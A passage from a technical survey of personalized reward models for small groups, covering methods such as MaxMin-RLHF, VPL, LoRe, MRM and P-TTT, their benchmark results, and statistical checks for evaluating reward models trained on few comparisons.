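The loss of safety and reasoning ability, which the paper calls a "personalization tax", seems to come from fine-tuning on preferences that have little to do with either, especially contradictory ones. The shared model wasn't personalized, yet it lost more safety than the separate models on every dataset. On P-SOUPS its reasoning score also fell further, from 84% to 58%, while the separate models' score fell to 77%. A small group that adapts a reward model should still repeat its safety tests afterwards, but these results are no reason to prefer a shared model.

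### Putting the worst-off group first

Two methods from 2024 try to protect minorities by optimizing the result for whichever group is doing worst, rather than the average result.

Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF first learns a reward model for each group, even when nobody has recorded who belongs to which. It starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on its assigned users and repeats until the assignments settle. After that, it trains a single policy. At each step it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward:

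$$\max_\pi\;\min_g\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r_g(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

GPT-4, judging by one minority's preferences, chose the MaxMin-RLHF policy's responses over the starting model's 60% of the time. A policy trained with a shared reward model won 45% of the time when the majority was ten times as large as the minority. But MaxMin-RLHF learned from 60 users split evenly between the two groups, so it is fairer to compare it with a shared reward model trained on an even split, whose policy won 52% of the time. The test used only 50 prompts, so part of the remaining difference may be luck.

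In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the policy learns by DPO, with a description of the group added to each prompt. The method minimizes the loss of the worst-off group:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the group's data. The algorithm keeps a weight for every group and raises it when the group's loss is high. It also corrects for size. If a group supplied $N_g$ of the $N$ comparisons, the algorithm multiplies the effect of each of them by $N/N_g$, so that small groups count as much as large ones. Ramesh and colleagues report that on survey data from different countries, this improved results for the worst-performing groups and narrowed the gaps between groups. They warn that concentrating on the worst group can lower the average, and they also propose a version that balances the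 two.

Neither method adds information about a group with few examples. Suppose a minority supplied 20 of 2,000 comparisons. The size correction makes each of these count 100 times, which also amplifies any careless answers and chance patterns among them. This gives the minority more influence over the policy, but its preferences still have to be learned from the same 20 comparisons.

The algorithm also uses a group's training loss to measure how well the policy serves that group, which can be misleading in a small sample. A large model can memorize 20 comparisons, bringing the group's training loss close to zero. The algorithm then prioritizes other groups, even if the policy does badly on this group's new questions. The opposite can happen to a group whose members disagree. If they split 11 to 8 between two responses, no model can bring the loss on that pair below 0.68, while the loss for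 a group that agrees 90% of the time can fall to 0.33. The algorithm would keep prioritizing the divided group even when no further improvement is possible.

MaxMin-RLHF has a similar weakness. If the minority's reward model was trained on 20 comparisons, its scores for new responses are mostly noise. Whenever that group appears to be the worst off, the policy trains on this noise, which hurts the majority too. The choice of the worst-off group is also partly arbitrary, because comparisons only determine the differences between a reward model's scores, so adding a constant to all of them fits the data equally well. Before comparing groups, a developer has to fix these constants, for example by setting every group's average score for the starting policy's responses to zero.

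Partial pooling would make the minority's reward model less noisy but also more like the majority's. If the minority's own data had a weight of 0.2, the minority could appear satisfied with a policy that mostly serves other people.

The more direct remedy is to collect more data from the small group. Suppose a developer has the budget to ask 2,000 people a yes/no question, and a minority makes up 1% of the population. A proportional sample would include only 20 people from the minority, and the standard error would be 11 percentage points for the minority and 1.1 for the majority. Sampling 1,000 people from each group instead would reduce the minority's error to 1.6 points while raising the majority's by only half a point.

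## Can a model learn from other groups how to adapt to a new one?

A small group can't always supply more data. Meta-learning tries to get more out of the examples it does have by letting a model practise on other groups first. One round of practice has four steps:

1. Pick a training group and split its examples at random into context examples and target examples.
2. Adapt the model to the group using only the context examples.
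3. Predict the labels of the target examples and measure the error.
4. Adjust the model's shared parameters so that the same adaptation would have given a smaller error on the targets.

Repeating these rounds over many groups minimizes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_g\Bigl[L\bigl(A_\theta(C_g),\,T_g\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $C_g$ and $T_g$ are the context and target examples of group $g$, $A_\theta(C_g)$ is the predictor that the method produces from the context, and $L$ is its loss on the targets.

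A reward model trained on a single group can reach zero training error by memorizing its examples. In meta-learning, memorizing a group's examples doesn't help, because the error is measured on target questions that are not among them. Training therefore favours ways of adapting that carry over to new questions.

How well a model adapts to a new group depends on which groups it practices on and how many. If no training group distrusts companies more than average, the model gets no practice at detecting that distrust. With only a few groups, it may learn to recognize those groups instead of learning how to adapt to a new one.

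### Reading examples or changing weights

In step 2, a model can take the context examples as part of its input while its parameters stay fixed, as GPO does. The alternative is to change some of the parameters to fit the context examples.

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced, also works through the input. An encoder network turns a user's comparisons $C$ into a probability distribution $q(z\mid C)$ over a hidden vector $z$, and the reward model takes a sample of $z$ along with each response. For a target pair in which the user preferred A, training maximizes

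$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C)}\bigl[\log P(y_A\succ y_B\mid x,z)\bigr]-D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)$$

The second term pulls every user's distribution towards the same starting distribution $p(z)$. If a user's comparisons carry little information, their distribution stays close to $p(z)$, much as in partial pooling.

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) introduces few-shot preference optimization, which puts the user's comparisons in the prompt of an ordinary language model. Training with DPO, or the closely related IPO, makes the response that the user chose on a held-out prompt more probable. Singh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on synthetic users and tested it on 50 real people. Each person made 9 choices, which went into the prompt, and then judged 11 new pairs of responses. They preferred FSPO's response to the untrained model's 68% of the time.

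Some of that 68% may not come from personalization. In tests on simulated users, a model that Singh and colleagues trained with IPO, without any information about the user, beat the untrained model 72% of the time, compared with 83% for FSPO. The study with real people did not include such an IPO model for comparison.

*PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) lets groups train a GPO module together without handing over their survey answers. Each group trains its own copy of the module, and a central server averages the copies' parameters, giving more weight to groups with more data. The server then sends the average back for another round. On groups that took no part in training, the alignment score was about 4% higher than with ordinary GPO.

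Srewa and colleagues also report that training converged 46% faster, after 634 rounds instead of 1,180 passes through the groups. But each round included six passes within every group, so 634 rounds contain about 3,800 passes. Their method therefore reduced communication but not computation, and the extra training may account for some of its higher score.

LoRe adapts by changing weights. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a low-rank model much like PReF, but a user's weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. A new user gets the weights with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss on that user's comparisons:

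$$w_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_{w}\sum_i L_{\text{BT}}(w;\,i)$$

The restrictions keep the weights from growing without limit, but nothing keeps them close to a typical user's weights. LoRe also doesn't train the model to adapt to new users, because training never tests whether weights fitted to a few of a user's comparisons predict that user's other choices.

### A learned starting point

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, add that practice to a low-rank model. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), gives every user the same starting weights $w_0$ and takes one gradient step on the user's context examples:

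$$w_u=w_0-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{BT}}(w_0;\,C_u)$$

The step size is $\alpha$. For a single comparison whose score gap is $g$ under the starting weights, the step works out as

$$w_u=w_0+\alpha\,\sigma(-g)\,\bigl(\phi(x,y_c)-\phi(x,y_r)\bigr)$$

where $\phi$ lists the base functions' scores, $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Suppose one base function scores formality and another scores length, and both weights start at 1. A user prefers a response that scores 2 points higher for formality but 1 point lower for length, so the gap is 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, the weight on formality rises to 1.27 and the weight on length falls to 0.87.

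MRM then measures the loss on the user's target examples. It adjusts both $w_0$ and the base functions to reduce that loss, accounting for how a different starting point would have changed the step. This way of learning a starting point is called model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML.

The best starting point is not always the average user. Suppose a single weight has an ideal value of 0 for Ana and 1 for Ben. One gradient step moves Ana's weight halfway to her ideal value and Ben's 90% of the way to his, because his comparisons are more informative. If both start from the average, 0.5, Ana ends at 0.25 and Ben at 0.95, and their squared errors add up to 0.065. If both start from 0.04, Ana ends at 0.02 and Ben at 0.90, and the total falls to about 0.01. The better starting point is close to Ana's ideal value because one step corrects 90% of Ben's error but only half of Ana's.

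Taking only one step also limits how far a few comparisons can move the weights. If a user's 5 comparisons are misleading, the user's weights still stay near the starting point, whereas LoRe would fit those comparisons as well as it could.

MRM gives more influence to users whom it serves badly. It multiplies each user's target loss $L_u$ by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_u-\tau}{\gamma}\right)$$

where the threshold $\tau$ separates the worse-served half of the users in a training batch from the rest, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the multiplier changes around it. Cai and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5. If two users have losses of 0.9 and 0.4 and the threshold lies halfway between them, the multipliers are 0.62 and 0.38, so the worse-served user's loss counts about 1.6 times as much.

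### Results on real people's choices

Cai and colleagues compared MRM with other methods on two datasets of real people's choices. They used data from 1,287 people in PRISM, the international survey of chatbot users, with about 6 conversations per person. They also used data from 40 annotators in Reddit TLDR, which contains choices between summaries of Reddit posts, with about 3,750 labelled pairs per annotator.

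Half of the people took part in training and the other half were new. Half of each person's data was used for training or adapting and the rest for testing, which left about three PRISM conversations per person for learning preferences. On Reddit TLDR, Cai and colleagues simulated scarce feedback by using only 100 or 150 pairs from each training user and 50 from each new user. They repeated each experiment 20 times with different splits.

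The table gives average accuracy across training users and new users. The starting model is always Skywork, a reward model already trained on general preference data.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR, 100 pairs per training user | Reddit TLDR, 150 pairs per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 without further training | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Shared reward model | 64.4% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
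| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| VPL | 64.3% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| MRM with Skywork V1 | 64.9% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| MRM with Skywork V2 | 65.3% | 69.6% | 69.7% |

GPO, VPL and LoRe all scored below the shared model on PRISM, so distinguishing between people did not improve their results. MRM's best score is 0.9 points above the shared model's, but part of that lead comes from newer embeddings. With Skywork V1 embeddings, which most of the other methods used, its lead is only 0.5 points.

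Training a shared model on PRISM users' own choices raised accuracy by 4.9 points over Skywork V1, about ten times the further gain from adding MRM. For a developer with little data from each person, training on choices from the right population matters much more than which method they use to distinguish between its members.

Differences of one or two tenths of a percentage point in the table aren't meaningful. The shared model scored 64.3% for PRISM's training users and 64.2% for its new users, but the reported average is 64.4%. The two groups are the same size, so their average should fall between their scores, and at least one of the three figures must be slightly wrong.

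### Where MRM's gain comes from

Cai and colleagues removed parts of MRM one at a time. The table shows the results for new users, including average accuracy for the users on whom each version did worst. The scores match those for PRISM with Skywork V1.

| Version | All users | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MRM | 64.9% | 37.9% | 43.9% | 53.2% |
| No extra influence for badly served users | 64.5% | 37.2% | 43.5% | 52.7% |
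| One network instead of base functions | 63.8% | 37.2% | 42.8% | 52.5% |
| Each user's weights trained separately | 63.1% | 36.1% | 41.9% | 51.4% |

Training each user's weights separately reduced accuracy the most. For users who took part in training, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 63.1%, below the shared model's 64.3%. LoRe scored about the same (63.0%), as expected, because it also fits low-rank weights without a learned starting point. Sharing base functions was therefore not enough to prevent overfitting on PRISM, even with only a couple of weights per user.

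MRM may do well partly because it personalizes so little. It used two base functions, so its ranking of responses depends on little more than the ratio of a user's two weights. With only one, any positive weight gives the same ranking, so every user gets the same predictions. Yet Cai and colleagues found that adding a second base function helped only slightly, and adding more didn't help further.

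The size of the step also suggests that MRM personalizes only modestly. Cai and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, whose first step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. The learning rate on PRISM was 0.001, so if the optimizer restarts for each user, MRM's single step changes each weight by only about 0.001. A change that small can reverse the ranking of two responses only if the base functions' scores are large or the responses were almost tied.

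Giving badly served users extra influence raised accuracy for the worst-served 10% by 0.7 points, about as much as that figure typically varied between random splits. When Cai and colleagues concentrated further on these users, counting only the worst-served 10% of each batch as hard cases, accuracy fell both overall and for the worst-served users.

On PRISM, every method did worse than random guessing for the worst-served 10% of people, though some of that is chance, since each person has few test comparisons. MRM did better than the other methods for the worst-served 10%, 20% and 50% on both datasets.

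Cai and colleagues also varied the number of examples from each new user. All the methods improved steadily with more examples, and MRM did best at every number. GPO and VPL did better than LoRe when examples were scarce, and LoRe improved noticeably only when it had more. This fits the idea that fitting a user's weights from scratch needs more data than starting from learned weights or using a trained encoder.

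### Why a shared model scores 50% on opposed users

Much larger gains appear in tests on simulated users with opposed tastes. Poddar and colleagues built a widely used set of these tests from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates responses for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. In one version, UF-P-2, one simulated user always prefers the more helpful response and the other always prefers the more honest one. They removed every pair of responses on which the two users agreed or had no preference.

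The two users therefore disagree about every remaining pair. If a shared reward model sides with the helpfulness user on a fraction $a$ of the pairs, it sides with the honesty user on the rest, and its average accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\,a+\tfrac12\,(1-a)=\tfrac12$$

This holds for any shared model, however good its judgment. A score near 50% on UF-P-2 results from how the dataset was filtered and doesn't show how a shared model would do with people who sometimes agree.

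UF-P-4 adds two users, one who cares about instruction following and one who cares about truthfulness. The four users never all agree on a pair, so they split either three to one or two to two. A shared model that sides with the majority is right for 75% of the users on a three-to-one split and 50% on an even split, so it can score somewhat above 50% overall.

The filtering also makes users unusually easy to identify. The two UF-P-2 users disagree about every pair, so a single context comparison is enough to tell them apart if the model can judge which response was more helpful and which more honest. Poddar and colleagues found that VPL, built on the small language model GPT-2, reached 74.8% on UF-P-2, compared with 49.8% for a shared model.

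### Models that ignore the labels

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models given a user's labelled comparisons in the prompt use the labels. They trained models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM, whose simulated users each combine ten reward models in their own proportions. Every prompt contained four of the user's comparisons.

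They then swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" on some or all of the context comparisons, leaving the responses unchanged. They kept a swap only if every simulated user whose preferences matched the new labels would prefer the other target response. A model that uses the labels correctly should reverse its prediction.

On average, the in-context models reversed only 14% of the predictions that were correct before the swap. On UF-P-2, the smaller model reversed 7%. Adding an instruction to pay attention to the labels raised that to 9%, but on UF-P-4 the same instruction lowered the rate from 21% to 8%.

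These models are small, and larger ones may use labels better. But size alone may not solve the problem, because the much larger models in Barreto and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance when their prompts included comparisons, although they had no training for the task.

The in-context models made some use of the context. On UF-P-2, the smaller one reached 97% accuracy on its training data with the context comparisons and 48% without them, but it scored 53% on test data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on accidental clues in the context, such as which questions it contained.

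Each target pair can appear twice in the training data, with opposite labels for the two users, so a model can't memorize the answer from the target alone. But the four context comparisons come from a pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million different sets, so almost every training example has a unique context. If an example keeps the same context throughout training, a model can memorize which answer goes with that set of comparisons and never use their labels.

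Meta-learning is supposed to prevent overfitting by testing each adaptation on separate targets. Here the model was trained repeatedly on the same combinations of context and target, so it fitted the targets too and overfitted to the examples of how to adapt instead of to one group's examples.

Drawing a new context each time a target comes up should make this kind of memorizing harder. GPO and FSPO train that way. Poddar and colleagues paired each target with four or eight different contexts and found this essential for training VPL's encoder on larger datasets.

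### Writing the comparisons into the weights

Wang and colleagues' own method, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), uses each comparison to change some of the language model's weights according to a fixed rule, so the model doesn't have to infer what the labels mean.

Some layers of the model multiply a list of numbers $k$ by a weight matrix $W$. For each context comparison, P-TTT takes this list at the last token of the chosen response, $k^+$, and at the last token of the rejected response, $k^-$. By that point the list reflects the whole response. The method then updates the matrix:

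$$W\leftarrow W+\eta\,v\,(k^+-k^-)^\top$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $v$ is a direction computed from the weights of the scoring head, which already point towards higher scores. The simplest case has a single such layer, with $v$ equal to the scoring head's weights. After all the context comparisons, the score of a new response then changes by

$$\Delta r=\eta\,\lVert v\rVert^2\sum_i\bigl(k_i^+-k_i^-\bigr)\cdot k_{\text{new}}$$

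The score rises if the new response resembles the user's chosen responses more than the rejected ones. For example, with one context comparison, a similarity of 0.8 to the chosen response and 0.3 to the rejected one gives a sum of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

Swapping all the labels changes the sign of the sum, so it exactly reverses the change in the gap between two target responses. The prediction reverses only if that change is larger in magnitude than the gap before adaptation. Suppose that gap is 0.3. If the context adds 0.5, swapping the labels makes the gap −0.2 instead of 0.8, and the prediction reverses. If the context adds only 0.2, swapping the labels leaves a gap of 0.1, and the prediction stays the same. In the label-reversal test, P-TTT reversed 78% of its initially correct predictions.

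This simple update rule is almost the same as the crude fit of a linear scoring head to a few comparisons, which does little better than chance in thousands of unstructured dimensions. The rule works in P-TTT because training adjusts all of the model's weights so that, after the update, the scores predict the user's choices on the targets. Training can therefore arrange the model's internal representations to make differences between users' tastes stand out.

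Both the practice and the update rule have to suit preferences. Replacing the rule with one designed for predicting the next word lowered accuracy on UF-P-2 from 75.4% to 50.1%. Updating and applying the weights at every token, instead of once per response, lowered accuracy to 59.5%.

P-TTT is also fast because it calculates its update directly. It took a little over half as long as putting the comparisons in the prompt and was 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning a model for each user.

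### Large gains on simulated users, small ones on real people

Wang and colleagues also retested several earlier methods, including GPO and MRM. The table gives accuracy with their 0.5-billion-parameter model and four context comparisons.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
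| GPO | 50.5% | 55.4% | 50.3% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| MRM | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

MRM and P-TTT both change weights in a direction that depends on which response the user chose, so the labels always affect the update. Methods that take comparisons as input have to learn to use the labels, and in these tests most of them apparently didn't. This would explain why MRM beat GPO by 19 points on UF-P-2. In Cai and colleagues' tests on real people's choices, MRM beat GPO by only 0.7 to 1.6 points. Wang and colleagues didn't test P-TTT on real people.

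Much of the difference between the UF-P-2 and PRISM results comes from the opposed tastes of UF-P-2's users. Identifying the user there can in principle raise accuracy from 50% to 100%. On PRISM, a shared model already captures what people agree on. Some of its remaining errors come from real differences between people, and others come from inconsistent choices that no method can predict. Cai and colleagues' results don't show how many errors come from each source.

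Scarce data isn't a complete explanation. Each training user in Reddit TLDR supplied 100 comparisons in one setting and 150 in the other, yet MRM's lead over the shared model for these users was 0.9 points in both when the two models used the same embeddings.

The simulated tests also provide little evidence about adapting to new groups. On UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, the test users are the same two or four as in training, so a method only has to recognize which user it has. PersonalLLM includes 20 new users alongside 100 from training, but Wang and colleagues report a single accuracy for all 120. Their shared model scored about 49% on PersonalLLM, compared with 74% in Dong and colleagues' tests and 90% in Lee and colleagues'. Either Wang and colleagues' version of the dataset contains far more disagreement, or their small models learned little from it.

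GPO's scores near 50% don't contradict its success in 2023. A comparison gives GPO much less information than the answer shares it received in the survey experiment, and two or four training users are few for a meta-learning method. But GPO also scored about 50% on PersonalLLM with 100 training users, so the small number of users can't be the only cause.

In both 2026 papers, the researchers who proposed the new method also ran the competing methods, which makes large differences harder to trust. Wang and colleagues measured VPL at 50.2% on UF-P-2, while Poddar and colleagues had reported 74.8%, almost the same as P-TTT's score. Wang and colleagues say they used the original code and followed its tuning guidelines. But the two papers used different language models and prepared the data separately, and either difference might have affected the results.

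In an appendix, Singh and colleagues report that FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out choices on PRISM, far higher than the other results on real people. IPO without information about the user predicted 61.7%, and none of the methods in Cai and colleagues' tests got above 65.3%. Singh and colleagues describe their test in a single paragraph and don't explain how they separated the context comparisons from the held-out ones. If both came from the same conversations, the prompts could have contained some of the responses that the model then had to judge.

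## How can one tell whether a reward model trained on few examples works?

A group that is too small to train a reward model on is usually too small to test one on. Suppose a group supplies 70 comparisons, and a developer trains on 20 of them and keeps 50 for testing. If the model's true accuracy is 65%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times 0.35}{50}}\approx 0.067$$

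or about 7 points, so any result between 52% and 78% would be unsurprising. A model that had learned nothing would still score 60% or more about one time in ten.

### Telling two methods apart

Comparing two methods takes even more data. If their true accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and each has its own test set, the number of independent comparisons needed per method is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

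The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For accuracies of 65% and 70%, $n$ is about 1,400.

Testing both methods on the same pairs usually lowers this number. Pairs that both methods get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between them. If the methods disagree on a fraction $q$ of the pairs and their accuracies differ by $\delta$, the number needed is about

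$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(q-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Methods built on the same embeddings tend to make the same mistakes, so testing them on the same pairs reduces the number of comparisons needed. If they disagree on 25% of pairs, 780 comparisons are enough to detect the 5-point difference, and if they disagree on 15%, 460 are enough. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 44% of pairs, and sharing the test set would not reduce the number.

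Fifty pairs are still far too few to tell which of two methods is better. If the methods disagree on 8 of the 50 pairs and one is right on 7 of those 8, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance 7% of the time even if the methods were equally accurate.

Cross-validation makes better use of a small sample. A developer can divide 20 comparisons into five sets of four and train the model five times, holding out a different set each time. Every comparison is then used for testing once, but the standard error of the measured accuracy is still about 11 points.

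Another option is to test a method on many groups. Seventy groups with 20 test comparisons each provide 1,400 comparisons, but if results within a group have a correlation of 0.05, these are only as informative as about 720 independent comparisons. This kind of test can show which method works best on average, but not whether a particular group's model works.

Language models can also simulate group members and judge as many pairs as the developer wants. Shenfeld and colleagues used this method to expand PRISM to 50 judgments per prompt. This almost eliminates sampling error, but the test then measures agreement with a language model's simulation of the group.

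### The worst-served users may only be unlucky

Small test sets can also mislead researchers who report accuracy for the users on whom a method did worst. Suppose a method predicts every user's choices with a true accuracy of 65%, and each user has ten test pairs. By chance, some users will score 40% and others 90%. The lowest-scoring tenth will average about 37%, which looks like a serious failure even though the method is equally accurate for everyone.

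To apply this to the published PRISM figures, we need the number of test pairs per user, and the evidence conflicts. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to a pseudonymous participant, so anyone with the data can count the test pairs, but the count depends on how researchers turn conversations into pairs. The dataset has 27,172 turns in 8,011 conversations, or about 3.4 turns per conversation, and Cai and colleagues kept users with about six conversations on average. If every turn gave one pair, each user would have about 20 pairs, half of them for testing. But Bose and colleagues, whose data split Cai and colleagues followed, report an average of only 3.8 to 3.9 training examples per user, so an equal split would leave about four pairs for testing.

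The table shows what luck alone would produce with different numbers of test pairs, next to MRM's published results for new users.

| | Lowest 10% | Lowest 20% | Lowest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck alone, 4 test pairs per user | 21% | 32% | 46% |
| Luck alone, 10 test pairs per user | 37% | 44% | 53% |
| Luck alone, 20 test pairs per user | 46% | 50% | 57% |
| MRM on PRISM, new users | 37.9% | 43.9% | 53.2% |

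If the researchers picked out the worst-served users separately in each test run, the MRM results can't have come from four pairs per user. Luck alone would have pushed the lowest tenth down to 21%, and real differences between users would have pushed it lower still. With ten pairs per user, luck alone would produce almost exactly the reported figures, so they would be no evidence that MRM served some users worse than others. With 20 pairs, some of the spread would be real. The number of pairs probably also varies between users, and those with the fewest are the most likely to land in the lowest tenth.

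A developer can avoid the problem by dividing each user's test pairs in half, then using the first half to find the users for whom the model is least accurate and the second half to measure its accuracy for them. If the model's true accuracy is 65% for every user, the second half will give about 65%.

### Checks on what the model has learned

The easiest check is to compare accuracy on the training examples with accuracy on new ones. If a model gets only 60% of its training comparisons right, it has barely fitted them, and the likely remedy is longer training or a higher learning rate. High training accuracy with low test accuracy rules out undertraining. Comparing the losses also helps, because scores can grow overconfident while accuracy stays the same.

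A large scoring head can fit any labels, so high training accuracy doesn't show that the model has learned a preference. The next check is to train the same model on shuffled labels. The developer swaps "preferred" and "rejected" in a random half of the training pairs for comparisons, or randomly reassigns each question's shares to its options for survey answers. The test labels stay unchanged.

If the model fits randomly shuffled labels as well as the real ones, its training accuracy isn't evidence that it has learned the group's preferences. If training on shuffled labels also gives the same test accuracy, that accuracy didn't come from the group's labels. It may come from a leak between training and test data, or from the model's earlier training. A single shuffled run isn't enough, because with 50 test comparisons it could score anywhere from 36% to 64% by luck. If the run with real labels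 beats all of 19 shuffled runs, the result is significant at the 5% level.

This check differs from the label-reversal test, which changes the labels in a trained model's context to see whether its predictions change accordingly. A useful variation is to train the model on another group's real labels for the same questions. If it does equally well with those labels, it has learned what people like in general rather than what distinguishes this group.

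A learning curve shows whether more data would help. The developer trains the model on 5, 10, 20 and 40 examples, repeats each size with several random selections, and plots the training and test error. If the test error keeps falling and the training error stays low, the model needs more examples. If the test error is flat, the cause of the remaining error is more likely to be the embeddings, the training settings or the method for turning scores into predictions.

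Bose and colleagues found that VPL's curve was flat because extra comparisons hardly changed the hidden vector that represents each user. But VPL improved steadily in Cai and colleagues' tests, so a flat curve may reflect one implementation of a method rather than the method itself.

### Keeping the test separate

All these checks fail if the test contains answers that the model could work out from its training data. With survey questions, this can happen when the data is split by answer option. Suppose a developer has 15 questions with four options each and sets aside 12 of the 60 question-option pairs at random. For about half of the 12, the other three options of the same question will all be in the training data. Since the four shares add up to 100%, the missing share can be found by subtraction. The developer should keep all the options of a question together, either in training or in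 the test.

The data should also be split by conversation, so that all turns of a conversation are in either the training set or the test set. In PRISM, a participant first rates the replies of several models, and the conversation then continues with the highest-rated one. A later turn therefore contains the reply that the participant preferred earlier. If the later turn is in the training set and the earlier one is in the test set, the training data reveals which reply the participant preferred in the test example.

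### What to compare it with

An accuracy of 65% may be good or bad, depending on how predictable people's choices are. A per-group reward model needs at least three baselines, evaluated on the same test pairs: the untrained starting model, a shared reward model, and SFT on the same examples. Beating the untrained model shows that training helped, and beating the shared model shows that the group's own data added something. Only the comparison with SFT shows whether the reward model was worth training.

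Copying a competing method's score from another paper isn't safe. The table gives accuracy for new PRISM users from two papers that describe nearly the same set-up.

| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork without further training | 57.3% | 59.5% |
| Shared reward model | 61.0% | 64.2% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% |

LoRe beat the shared model by 10 points in its inventors' tests but trailed it by a point in tests by the inventors of a competing method. Sampling error can't explain the reversal, because the standard error is about 1 point even with only four test pairs for each of the 643 new users. On Reddit summaries, the Skywork model scored 56.8% in one paper and 62.6% in the other, without being trained in either, so the two papers must have used different test pairs or different versions of Skywork. This difference may not account for the whole reversal,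 which neither paper explains.

### How high could accuracy go?

People are inconsistent, so even a perfect model of someone's preferences can't predict all of that person's choices. To find the ceiling, a developer can ask people to judge some pairs twice. If a person's choice matches their settled preference with probability $q$ on every pair, the probability of making the same choice twice is

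$$a=q^2+(1-q)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If people repeat 80% of their choices, $q$ is 89%. This is the highest possible ceiling, because it assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If people are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the ceiling is only 80%.

Disagreement between people also limits how accurate a model can be when it doesn't know which member of a group is choosing. If a group splits 11 to 8 between two answers, the best possible prediction is right for 58% of its members.

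A model's accuracy can be far below such a limit. On Reddit summaries, Dong and colleagues' shared model was 64% accurate, while annotators agreed with the majority 81 to 87% of the time. The agreement figures may be inflated, though. If the majority includes the annotator's own vote, five people choosing by coin toss would each agree with it 69% of the time.

Neither Bose and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues report how often PRISM's participants would repeat their choices. Without that figure, we can't tell whether 65% is near the highest achievable score or far below it.

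### Does higher accuracy lead to better responses?

Accuracy on pairs imperfectly predicts how well a reward model will select responses or train a policy. Suppose a reward model scores 16 responses and orders 15 of them perfectly, but puts the worst one on top. It gets 105 of the 120 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5%, but best-of-16 selection returns the worst response. If another model puts the best response first and orders the rest at random, its accuracy is only about 56%, but best-of-16 selection returns the best response every time.

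*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested the connection directly. Its benchmark has 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. The questions come from an existing dataset that also contains each user's earlier posts and a rubric, which lists the points the user wanted an answer to cover. For example, a student who asks whether to tell their supervisor that they are bored with their PhD wants advice on communicating with the supervisor.

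Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that followed the rubric and one that avoided it. Human annotators scored both from 1 to 5. For covering the user's points, the answers that followed the rubric averaged about 4.9, and those that avoided it averaged about 1.5.

The best accuracy was 75.9%, which Gemini 3 Flash reached on the lifestyle questions. When given the rubrics, it got 98 to 99% right. Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personalization, but most of their tests, including the one that gave 75.9%, left out the user's history, so the models had no information about the user. Adding the raw history to general reward models lowered their accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first used the history to predict the rubric.

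The models scored well above 50% without knowing the user, partly because the two answers also differ in other ways. The annotators rated the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. A simple classifier that used only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" picked the preferred answer 61 to 65% of the time. Those 11 to 15 points above chance are a large part of the best model's lead over chance, although Ma and colleagues treat the result as evidence that style is not a reliable shortcut.

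They then used six of the reward models to improve a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters, by best-of-16 selection and by reinforcement learning. A larger language model scored the results against the rubrics. The small model's original responses scored 0.14. The accuracies below are averages over the three subjects.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Score, best of 16 | Score, reinforcement learning |
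|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion parameters | 70.9% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Skywork V2, 8 billion | 68.5% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Skywork V2, 1 billion | 66.9% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Skywork V2, 3 billion | 66.8% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 65.9% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
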